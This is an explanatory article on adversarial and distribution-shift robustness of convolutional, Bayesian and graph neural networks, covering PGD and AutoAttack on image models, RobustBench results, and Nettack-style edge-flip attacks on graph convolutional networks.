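# Adversarial robustness of graph neural networks compared with Bayesian and convolutional networks

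## The three kinds of network and the two kinds of robustness

A classification network turns an input, such as a photograph, into a probability for each possible class. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the network, until those probabilities fit a set of labelled examples. Robustness is the network's ability to stay accurate when its input changes, either because an opponent has altered it or because the data it receives in use differ from the training data. Most of what researchers know about robustness comes from image classifiers. Graph neural networks take in a different kind of data, and Bayesian neural networks differ in how they treat their weights.

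### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network (CNN) takes in a grid of numbers. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, for example, has red, green and blue values at each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. The network slides small filters across this grid. A filter is a block of weights covering, say, three by three pixels, and at every position the network multiplies those weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. One filter may give a large result wherever a dark area meets a light one, and another wherever a patch of green appears. Because the network uses the same weights at every position, a shape produces the same response in the corner of the picture as in the middle. The results form new grids, later layers apply their own filters to those, and the last layer converts the final values into class probabilities.

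### Graph neural networks

Filters of this kind depend on a fixed layout, in which every pixel has one neighbour above it and one to its left. A graph has no such layout. It consists of nodes joined by edges, such as documents joined by citations, atoms by bonds, or people by friendships. Each node usually carries features, a row of numbers that describes it. An adjacency matrix records the edges in a table, with a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. The table looks like an image, but *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) points out that the nodes have no natural order, so a filter sliding over the table would give different answers depending on how the nodes were numbered.

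A graph neural network (GNN) therefore combines each node's features with a summary of its neighbours' features that doesn't depend on their order, such as the sum or mean. It uses the same weights for every node. After one round, a node's updated features reflect its neighbours, after two rounds they also reflect its neighbours' neighbours, and so on. The output may be a label for each node, a score for each pair of nodes that might share an edge, or one label for the whole graph.

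The standard example is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced and which serves as the undefended baseline in much of the work on graph robustness. One layer of it computes

H′ = σ(ÂHW)

Here H is a table with one row of features per node, and H′ is the table the layer outputs. W holds the weights that training adjusts, and σ is a simple function applied to every entry, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Â is the adjacency matrix after two modifications, which a four-node graph can illustrate.

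Suppose that documents 1, 2 and 3 all share links with one another, and that document 4 shares a link only with document 3. First, every document receives a link to itself, since otherwise its own features would drop out of the sum. Counting those self-links, the four documents now have 3, 3, 4 and 2 links. Next, the entry for each linked pair is divided by the square root of the product of the two counts, which keeps well-connected nodes from swamping the rest and keeps the numbers stable over several layers. The result is Â:

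| | Doc 1 | Doc 2 | Doc 3 | Doc 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doc 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Doc 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Doc 3 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Doc 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Suppose each document has a single feature, which is 1 if it contains the word "protein" and 0 if not, and only documents 1 and 2 contain it. H is then the column 1, 1, 0, 0. If W is the number 1, the first layer gives 0.67, 0.67, 0.58 and 0. A second layer with the same W gives document 4 the value 0.35 × 0.58, or about 0.20, although neither document 4 nor its only neighbour contains the word.

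In practice W is a matrix with a row for each incoming feature and a column for each outgoing one. Kipf and Welling used two such layers on Cora, a citation network used throughout this literature. The second layer outputs class probabilities. Cora has 2,708 documents, 5,429 links, 1,433 word features and seven subject classes. Kipf and Welling trained on only 20 labelled documents per class, which works because linked documents tend to share a subject.

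### Bayesian neural networks

Ordinary training produces a single value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) instead has a probability distribution over the weights. Training starts from a prior, a distribution chosen before seeing any data, and uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that explain the training data well. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Jospin, Laga and colleagues, 2020) notes that definitions vary slightly, but that most authors would accept "a stochastic artificial neural network trained using Bayesian inference".

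To classify an input x, the BNN should average the predictions of all possible settings of the weights, each counted according to its posterior probability. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a neural network. The usual substitute is to draw M sets of weights, w₁ to w_M, from the posterior (or, more often, from an approximation to it) and take the plain mean:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/M) × [p(y | x, w₁) + … + p(y | x, w_M)]

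The left-hand side is the probability of label y for input x, given the training data D. If three sampled networks give the label "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the BNN's prediction is 0.6. Jospin and colleagues treat greater disagreement among the samples as a sign of higher uncertainty. This uncertainty estimate is the main reason for building a BNN, and it is why some researchers hoped that BNNs would resist attacks, or at least reveal when one was under way.

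### Why the families overlap

The three kinds of network overlap. "Graph" describes a type of data, while "Bayesian" describes a way of treating weights that can be applied to almost any architecture. Jospin and colleagues' recipe for a Bayesian neural network starts with choosing an architecture and then a prior.

Convolutional BNNs are common. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) built one from ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, and ran it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Bayesian GNNs also exist. In *Bayesian graph convolutional neural networks for semi-supervised classification*, Zhang, Pal and colleagues (2018) treated the observed graph as one draw from a family of random graphs, because real graphs often come from noisy data. *Bayesian Graph Convolutional Neural Networks using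 Node Copying* (2019) describes another way of sampling graphs, for a GCN whose random weights come from switching off parts of the network at random. In this work, "Bayesian" covers uncertainty about the graph's edges as well as the network's weights.

A GCN on Cora and a Bayesian ResNet on CIFAR-10 differ in data, architecture and treatment of weights, so any of these could cause a difference in robustness between them.

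### Worst cases and shifts

Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) reviewed 380 papers in *A.I. Robustness* and found that robustness was ill-defined across the field. They sorted it into two main branches, robustness to adversarial perturbations and robustness to natural ones.

An adversarial perturbation is a change that somebody has chosen because it does damage. The attacker looks for

the maximum of L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

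where x is the input, y its correct label and f the network. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The perturbation is δ, and ε is the budget, the limit on its size. For a BNN, f stands for the averaged prediction, since that is what the user sees. The maximum is generally too hard to find exactly, and attackers approximate it, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps in whatever direction raises the loss.

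The formula does not specify how to measure the size of δ. Tocchetti and colleagues list three common choices: the largest change to any single number (L∞), the straight-line distance (L2) and the count of numbers changed (L0). Image attacks mostly use L∞. On a graph, the attacker may alter node features or add and delete edges, and the limit on edge changes is usually a count. In the four-document example, adding a link between documents 1 and 4 raises document 4's first-layer value from 0 to 0.29 without changing any document's text.

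Distribution shift is a difference between training data and deployment data that no opponent chose, such as fog in front of a camera or a year's worth of new papers in a citation network. For image classifiers, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) defines corruption robustness as average accuracy over a range of corruptions, and adversarial robustness as accuracy under the worst perturbation within a small budget. The paper's benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, each at five levels of severity.

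Average-case and worst-case scores can differ widely. If a classifier correctly labels 97 of 100 altered versions of a photograph, its average-case score for that photograph is 97%. If all 100 versions lie within the attacker's budget, its worst-case score is zero, because the attacker will pick one of the three it gets wrong.

Errors under attack and errors under random noise may still have a common cause. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued from both theory and experiment that they are manifestations of the same phenomenon, and recommended that anyone proposing an adversarial defence also consider testing it on benchmarks such as ImageNet-C. Their argument concerns image classifiers and noise added to pixel values, so it does not carry over directly to the edges of a graph, which are either present or absent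 and cannot be changed slightly by Gaussian noise.

### When the attacker acts, and what the attacker knows

An evasion attack changes the input after training, so the model's weights stay the same. A poisoning attack changes the training data, and so changes the weights. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (Sun, Dou and colleagues, 2018) fits both into one objective, in which the attacker picks an altered graph, within the budget, that maximises the loss of a trained model. The attack is evasion if that model was trained on the original graph and poisoning if it was trained on the altered one. Poisoning is harder to compute because every candidate change to the graph also changes the model under attack. The distinction applies well beyond graphs, and the general taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) has separate sections for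 evasion and poisoning.

Attackers also differ in what they can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights and gradients (the directions in which a small change to the input raises the loss). In a grey-box attack, the attacker has only some of this information, such as the training data but not the weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Sun and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most dangerous when they work, because they require the least of the attacker, but found that most of the graph papers in their survey studied white-box attacks. White-box attacks are more informative for measuring robustness, because a model that withstands attacks only while its weights are secret may have little protection once they are known.

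Research on graphs also distinguishes between inductive and transductive learning, which image research seldom needs to do. In inductive learning, the model trains on one set of examples and then labels others that were not available during training. Image classifiers normally work this way. In transductive learning, the test nodes are already in the graph during training, with their features and edges visible and only their labels hidden. In Kipf and Welling's transductive experiment on Cora, the network had access to all 2,708 documents while it learned from 140 labels.

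This makes evasion and poisoning hard to separate. Somebody who adds an edge to a test node before training has altered the training data, even if the test node was the only target. Sun and colleagues report that, for this reason, most of the graph attacks they surveyed were poisoning attacks, with the model retrained after each change to the data. The setting also affects how widely a result applies. Bahi warns that a network can do well transductively by memorising positions in one graph and then fail on new nodes, which a deployed system encounters every day.

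### What an attack proves and what a certificate proves

For a given input, let r be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction. A larger r means a more robust prediction, but computing r exactly is usually infeasible, so researchers look for upper and lower bounds on it.

A successful attack gives an upper bound on r. If a perturbation of size 5 changes the answer, then r is at most 5. A failed attack gives no bound, because the search may have missed a perturbation that works. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives this as the reason for restarting an attack from several random points before drawing any conclusion. More restarts make a miss less likely, but they can't prove that no such perturbation exists. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) calls it irresponsible to rely only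 on adversarial training (training on attacked inputs) in safety-critical tasks, because a stronger attack may always turn up.

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to some size changes the model's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. It gives a lower bound on robustness, and this bound tends to be conservative, so a model may be robust to much larger perturbations than can be certified.

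The same reasoning applies to robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 images with a fixed attack budget. If the best known attack leaves 400 of them correctly classified, robust accuracy is at most 40%. If certificates cover 250 correctly classified images, it is at least 25%. A wide gap between these bounds may mean a weak attack, a loose certificate or both. For a fixed model and budget, better attacks can only lower the upper bound, and better proofs can only raise the lower bound. The upper bound has often fallen in practice. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) describes a pattern in which stronger attacks soon break the defences built against earlier ones.

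Some papers state these bounds in terms of loss, which reverses their directions. The loss an attack achieves is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a certificate gives an upper bound. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that training a network to minimise the loss an attack finds can produce weights for which the attack searches badly, so the worst-case loss looks lower than it is. Minimising an upper bound is safer, because the loss looks too high at weights where the bound is loose, and training moves away from them.

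The two bounds enclose the same quantity only if they refer to the same kind of change. For example, a proof that covers altered node features does not rule out attacks that add edges.

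## How robustness is tested on convolutional image models

Image researchers have largely agreed on which changes an attacker may make, so scores from different laboratories usually refer to the same problem. On CIFAR-10, the most common limit is an L∞ limit of 8/255. Papers rescale pixel values from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1, so the attacker can raise or lower each of an image's 3,072 values by at most 8 of the original levels. On ImageNet, which has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual L∞ limit is 4/255. Researchers also test CIFAR-10 models with an L2 limit of 0.5 on the rescaled values.

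The two types of budget permit quite different attacks. Under the L2 budget, an attacker could change a single number by 127 levels or every number by about 2. The L∞ budget lets the attacker change every number by 8 levels, which produces an L2 change of about 1.7, more than three times the L2 limit.

Accuracy under attack also falls as the budget grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that 18-layer networks trained to resist PGD on CIFAR-10 were 47% accurate under attack at a budget of 8/255, 33% at 12/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255.

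### From one gradient step to many

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry for each pixel value, positive if a small increase in that value would raise the loss and negative if it would lower it. FGSM uses only the signs of these entries and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the pixel values, no other change within the L∞ budget could raise it more. A real network's loss is not linear, so the direction that raises it most at the original image may no longer do so once the pixel values have changed by a few levels.

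PGD takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Madry, Makelov and colleagues made it the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Each step computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)))

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns any value that has left the allowed range to the nearest point inside it. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. The table follows three pixel values through one step, partway through an attack with a budget of 8 levels and a step size of 2.

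| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 120 | 200 | 3 |
| Allowed range | 112 to 128 | 192 to 208 | 0 to 11 |
| Attacked image before the step | 127 | 196 | 1 |
| Sign of the gradient | + | + | − |
| After the step | 129 | 198 | −1 |
| After projection | 128 | 198 | 0 |

The first value has reached the edge of the budget, and the third has reached the bottom of the pixel scale. The second shows the advantage of PGD over FGSM. If its gradient was negative at the original image, FGSM would have moved it straight to 192. PGD had lowered it only to 196 when the gradient changed sign, so the next step raises it.

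For an L2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks the total change whenever it exceeds the limit.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training runs the attack during training. Madry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over w of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_w(x + δ), y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the most damaging change to each image, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by finding weights w for which even that change does little damage. In practice, the training program runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. It repeats this for the next batch, using the new weights to compute the attack. With ten PGD steps, each update takes about eleven forward-and-backward passes through the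 network instead of one. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) identifies this extra computation as an obstacle to training larger models.

Using a single attack step in training saves most of that computation, but it can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack but remains vulnerable to PGD. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation*, N-FGSM, a one-step method that adds random noise first, reached 22.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, compared with 23.8% for PGD training. At 32/255, its robust accuracy fell to zero, while PGD training kept 4.1%.

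TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, trains a network both to classify clean images correctly and to keep its output stable under attack. A number β sets the weight on stability. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied β for a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and relates each patch to all the others instead of sliding filters across the image. Raising β from 2 to 6 on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.3% with β at 3 and then fell to 70.7%, so raising β further reduced clean accuracy without improving robustness.

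### Defences that only looked robust

Many other defences did well until somebody designed an attack specifically against them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting attacked images, and all ten failed. They included the detector in the attack's loss, so that each step pushed the image towards being both misclassified and accepted as normal.

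In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which are zero, unstable or misleading, so a gradient attack fails even though the model is not robust. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

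Suppose such a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel nearly always leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Yet moving a pixel from 111 to 113 changes its rounded value from 96 to 128. The attacker can keep the rounding when running the network forwards, but treat it as returning its input unchanged when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues called this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They attacked defences that add randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

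They also listed signs that an attack is probably at fault: PGD does no better than a one-step attack, an attacker who can see the weights does no better than one who cannot, or an attack with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fails. An unlimited attack should succeed every time, since the attacker could replace the picture altogether.

An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence. Researchers soon began to report adaptive attacks on their own defences, but these attacks were often too weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen such defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020).

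Gradient obfuscation persists in current work. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, proposes a final layer that classifies an image by its distance from typical members of each class. Wang acknowledges that this layer obfuscates gradients, and so attacks it through two stand-ins with usable gradients, one of which is the original classifier, and also with an attack that needs no gradients. In these tests, the layer raised one ImageNet model's robust accuracy from 58.3% to 60.6%. Wang designed both the defence and the attack, so the 2.3-point gain needs independent testing before anyone relies on it.

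### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take expert work and differ from one defence to the next, which makes their results hard to compare. Plain PGD results are almost as hard to compare, because each researcher chooses the number of steps, the step size, the number of restarts and the loss, and a poor choice makes the model look more robust than it is. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) cites evidence that PGD overestimates robustness, and says this evidence led Croce and Hein to develop AutoAttack in 2020. Faulty code can also make a model look too robust, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns against using off-the-shelf attack implementations without validating them.

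AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists:

- Auto-PGD with the ordinary training loss. This version of PGD adjusts its own step size when progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss built from the gaps between the network's raw class scores. Multiplying all the scores by the same number leaves this loss unchanged, so extreme confidence cannot flatten its gradient.
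- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which looks for the smallest change that carries the image into a chosen wrong class.
- Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients at all.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly before any attack and after each of the four attacks. The settings are the same for every model, so a researcher cannot raise a score by tuning the attacks badly. Square Attack gives some protection against obfuscated gradients. The result is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

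*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. Its maintainers value adaptive evaluations but say they are "very time-consuming and cannot be standardized". The leaderboard therefore accepts only models that generally have non-zero gradients, produce deterministic output, and run no optimisation of their own while classifying. The requirement for deterministic output excludes Bayesian networks that draw new weights for each prediction. The leaderboard focuses on defences tested by attack rather than methods that come with a proof, such as randomised smoothing. When an adaptive attack reduces a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard adds the lower figure as the "best known" robust accuracy.

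### What the leaderboard shows

In April 2026 RobustBench listed 98 defended models and one undefended model for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. These six entries show the range:

| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader (WideResNet-94-16, 2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Neural ODE defence (2021) | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
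| Madry and colleagues' PGD training (2017) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| k-Winners-Take-All (2020) | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Undefended WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A WideResNet is a convolutional network with unusually wide layers. The leading one has 94 layers and was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. The best score rose by about 22 points in the roughly three years after Madry and colleagues' 2017 paper, reaching 65.87% in late 2020, and has risen by about 8 points since. The April 2026 leaderboard has no entries from after 2024.

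The last two columns differ where another attack reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack did. MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's features, would rank first on AutoAttack alone, but Auto-PGD combined with BPDA lowers it to second. The Neural ODE defence lost seven points to a transfer attack computed on the model from which the defence was built. However, AutoAttack alone reduced four published defences to below 2% accuracy.

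The upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy nearly meet for one entry, a small convolutional network trained for provable robustness. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, and proofs guarantee 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. This training greatly reduced its clean accuracy, to only 44.73%.

The measured loss of clean accuracy from a defence depends on which undefended network is used for comparison. A defended WideResNet-28-10 on the leaderboard has 92.16% clean accuracy and 67.73% robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy is only 2.6 points below that of the undefended network of the same design. Most entries lose more. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found an average loss of 7.9 points among the 41 CIFAR-10 models for which he had the undefended accuracy of exactly the same architecture, and 14.0 points among ten CIFAR-100 models. He complains that papers on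 robustness rarely report this baseline. However, he ranks models by raw AutoAttack scores, which puts MeanSparse first.

Scores are lower on harder datasets. In April 2026, the RobustBench leader on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, had 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy. On ImageNet at 4/255, Bunzel's average for 30 models was 73.12% clean and 46.69% robust. Wang calls a model by Xu and colleagues the state of the art on ImageNet and measured its accuracy at 78.5% clean and 58.3% robust on 5,000 images. A MeanSparse model had 58.5% robust accuracy in the same test, but the difference of ten images is too small to show which model is better.

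The main criticism of the leaderboard is that its test is too narrow. A model that resists small L∞ changes may be weak against other kinds. *Auto-ART* (2026), a preprint that attacked ten of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models under several norms, reports a worst-case gap of 23.5 points. That figure depends on the attack budgets, and the L2 budgets went up to 2.0, four times the leaderboard's limit. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found AutoAttack too strong for comparing ordinary models, because nearly all those without adversarial training fell below 10% accuracy. It also cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect.

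Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, object that robust accuracy depends on the chosen attack, norm and budget, and that it is slow to compute. AutoAttack took about 5.4 hours to test one large ImageNet model on 1,000 images on a high-end graphics processor. Their own results show, however, that the choice of attack can matter less for ranking models than for scoring them. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers, a 50-step PGD attack and AutoAttack gave different orders for only three of the 91 possible pairs.

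### Where transformers have overtaken convolutional networks

Convolutional networks still dominate the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. In April 2026, the highest-ranked transformer was 44th, with 57.58% robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues have since reported a transformer with 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy, which would have ranked first but was not on the April leaderboard.

Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that lack of data had held transformers back. A smaller version reached 56.9% accuracy under a PGD attack when trained only on CIFAR-10 images, and 73.8% when synthetic images made up nine tenths of its training mix. The record is weaker evidence about architecture, because the winning transformer trained for 10,000 passes through the data. When they limited the smaller transformer to 2,000 passes, it only narrowly beat a WideResNet, by 71.31% to 70.69%, though with about a third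 as many parameters.

Wu and colleagues describe the leading entries on ImageNet as transformers. The strongest include Swin-L, which computes attention within small windows of the image and so shares some of the locality of a convolutional network. Convolutional networks rank close behind. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) found Swin and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, among the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models in February 2025.

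Small design choices can matter as much as the choice between the two families. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced the first layer in both families, which cuts the image into patches, with a short stack of convolutions. This improved robustness, particularly against L1 and L2 attacks not used in training, and the modified ConvNeXt gave the best L∞ results.

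### Corruptions and natural shifts

Tests of distribution shift need no search for a worst case. Some of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. For corruption c,

CE_c = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

where E₁ to E₅ are the model's error rates at the five levels of severity and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. If a model gets 40% of foggy images wrong on average and AlexNet gets 80% wrong, the model's corruption error for fog is 50%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 types, and lower is better.

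In the 2019 paper that introduced the benchmark, ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, had an mCE of 76.7%. The paper also gave a relative score that counts only the errors a corruption adds. ResNet-50 scored 105% on this measure, slightly worse than AlexNet, so its advantage on corrupted images came from its higher accuracy on clean ones.

Repeated use of one set of corruptions can also make progress look greater than it is. RobustBench has a separate leaderboard for corruptions, and in 2022 it added a second set that accounts for scene depth, partly because models might have overfitted to ImageNet-C.

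Robustness to attack does not guarantee robustness to corruption. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 helped against noise but reduced accuracy under fog and changes in contrast. At the most severe contrast level, their adversarially trained model was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for the ordinary one.

Other test sets use real images that differ from the training data but are not artificially corrupted. For ImageNetV2, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new photographs by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could, and accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ObjectNet shows household objects from odd angles and in unusual places. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that its creators chose because ResNet-50 misclassified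 them, so low scores for similar networks partly result from that selection.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) used these sets to test CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million images and their captions. They compared its largest vision transformer with a ResNet-101 of equal accuracy on ImageNet:

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP transformer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
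| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The transformer's advantage in the table may not be due to its architecture, since the two models had very different training data and only the ResNet was trained on ImageNet's labels. CLIP's convolutional versions also lost much less accuracy under these shifts than ordinary ImageNet models did, which suggests that training mattered more than architecture.

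## How an attack on a graph is computed

PGD on an image changes each pixel value by a level or two, recalculates the gradient and repeats. An attacker can't take such small steps on a graph's edges, because the only possible change is to flip an entry in the adjacency matrix, which adds a missing edge or deletes an existing one. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, such as a hundredth of an edge, and may poorly predict the effect of adding or deleting a whole edge.

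The attacker also has far more changes to choose from. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, while Cora's 2,708 documents form about 3.7 million pairs, and each pair is a possible flip. Doubling the number of nodes roughly quadruples the number of pairs. An attacker choosing just two flips on Cora has about 6.7 trillion options, so nobody can try every combination.

Unlike a changed pixel, which affects the classification of one image, a changed edge can affect many nodes, because a two-layer GCN's prediction for each node depends on everything within two links of it. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) therefore distinguishes the target, whose prediction the attacker wants to change, from the nodes that the attacker controls. A direct attack alters the target's own links or features. An influencer attack alters only those of other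 nodes, as when a fraudster hijacks several accounts to change the classification of another.

### Averaging over neighbours

A simplified network shows how many flips an attack may need. Suppose each node has a score of +1 or −1, and the network assigns a node to one of two classes by the sign of the mean score over the node and its neighbours.

Suppose a node and its three neighbours have scores of +1, +1, +1 and −1. The scores add up to 2, so their mean is 0.5. The attacker can link the node to a new neighbour with a score of −1 or cut its link to a neighbour with a score of +1. Either flip lowers the sum by 1, so two flips bring it to zero and three make the mean negative.

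In a node with 30 neighbours, suppose 23 of the 31 scores are +1 and 8 are −1. The mean is 0.48, almost the same as before, but the sum is 15, so the attacker needs 16 flips instead of three. Those 16 flips are about half the node's number of links, while three flips equal all the links of the smaller node. Which node looks more robust therefore depends on whether the budget is a fixed number of flips or a proportion of the node's links.

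The smaller node also shows that the gradient can be inaccurate. If a new neighbour with a score of −1 joins with weight a, the mean becomes (2 − a)/(4 + a). The slope at a = 0 is −0.375, which predicts a mean of 0.125 at a = 1, when the edge is complete. The actual mean is 0.2. This error is modest, but Zügner and colleagues compared gradients with actual changes in the loss for a graph network and found that in some cases even the signs differed.

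### Nettack

Zügner and colleagues' attack, Nettack, calculates the effect of each edge flip exactly instead of estimating it from a gradient. To make this affordable, it attacks a surrogate, a simpler network that stands in for the real one. The surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the function σ between its layers, so its raw class scores are

Â²XW

where X holds the original node features and W combines the weights of both layers. The attacker trains this surrogate on the clean graph and then keeps W fixed. The attack loss is the highest score of any wrong class for the target, minus the score of the correct class. It becomes positive when the surrogate misclassifies the target.

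If the attacker changes only edges, XW stays the same, and the target's scores depend on a single row of Â². Most of that row is zero because only nodes within two edges of the target contribute. Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry after a flip (adding or removing an edge) without recalculating the matrix. Nettack uses this formula to score every permitted flip, makes the best one, and repeats this on the altered graph until the budget runs out.

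At each step Nettack also considers changing a feature, such as adding a word to a document. The surrogate's scores are linear in the features, so the gradient gives the exact effect of such a change. Nettack then makes whichever change raises the loss more, provided it preserves certain statistics of the graph and its features. Choosing one change at a time keeps the search manageable, but can miss two changes that work only together.

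Zügner and colleagues tested the attack on Cora-ML and Citeseer, two citation networks, and on PolBlogs, a network of political blogs. In each run they chose 40 correctly classified targets: the ten most confident predictions, the ten least confident and 20 at random. The budget for each target was its number of links plus two. They then trained a real GCN on the altered graph and counted the targets that it still classified correctly:

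| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Random links to nodes of other classes | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Direct gradient attack | 3% | 7% | 41% |
| Nettack, direct | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Nettack, influencer | 67% | 62% | 86% |

The direct attack worked even though Nettack had no access to the final GCN, which was trained after the changes. Influencer attacks, which used five random neighbours of the target, were much weaker. The gradient attack came close to Nettack on the citation networks but did worse than random links on PolBlogs.

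These budgets were generous. In the averaging example, a budget equal to the node's number of links plus two would allow 5 flips against the smaller node, where 3 are enough, and 32 against the larger one, where 16 are enough. Zügner and colleagues' results by degree (the number of links a node has) fit this pattern. After the attack, 0.3% of targets with one to five links were still correctly classified, compared with 5% of those with 100 or more.

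### FGA and PGD on edges

Gradients are still useful because one calculation scores every possible flip. *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding* (2018) introduced FGA, which computes the gradient of a GCN's loss for each pair of nodes and flips the pair with the largest absolute value. It adds a missing edge if the gradient is positive and deletes an existing edge if it is negative. The attacker recalculates the gradient after each flip and stops at the limit. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) describes a faster version that computes the gradient once and flips all the highest-scoring pairs together.

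PGD needs continuous variables. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2019) provides them by giving each possible flip a value between 0 and 1. During the search, a missing edge with a value of 0.3 gets weight 0.3, and an existing edge with the same value gets weight 0.7. The attacker takes a gradient step on all the values, then projects them so that each lies between 0 and 1 and their sum does not exceed the budget. At the end, the attacker samples whole flips, using the values as probabilities.

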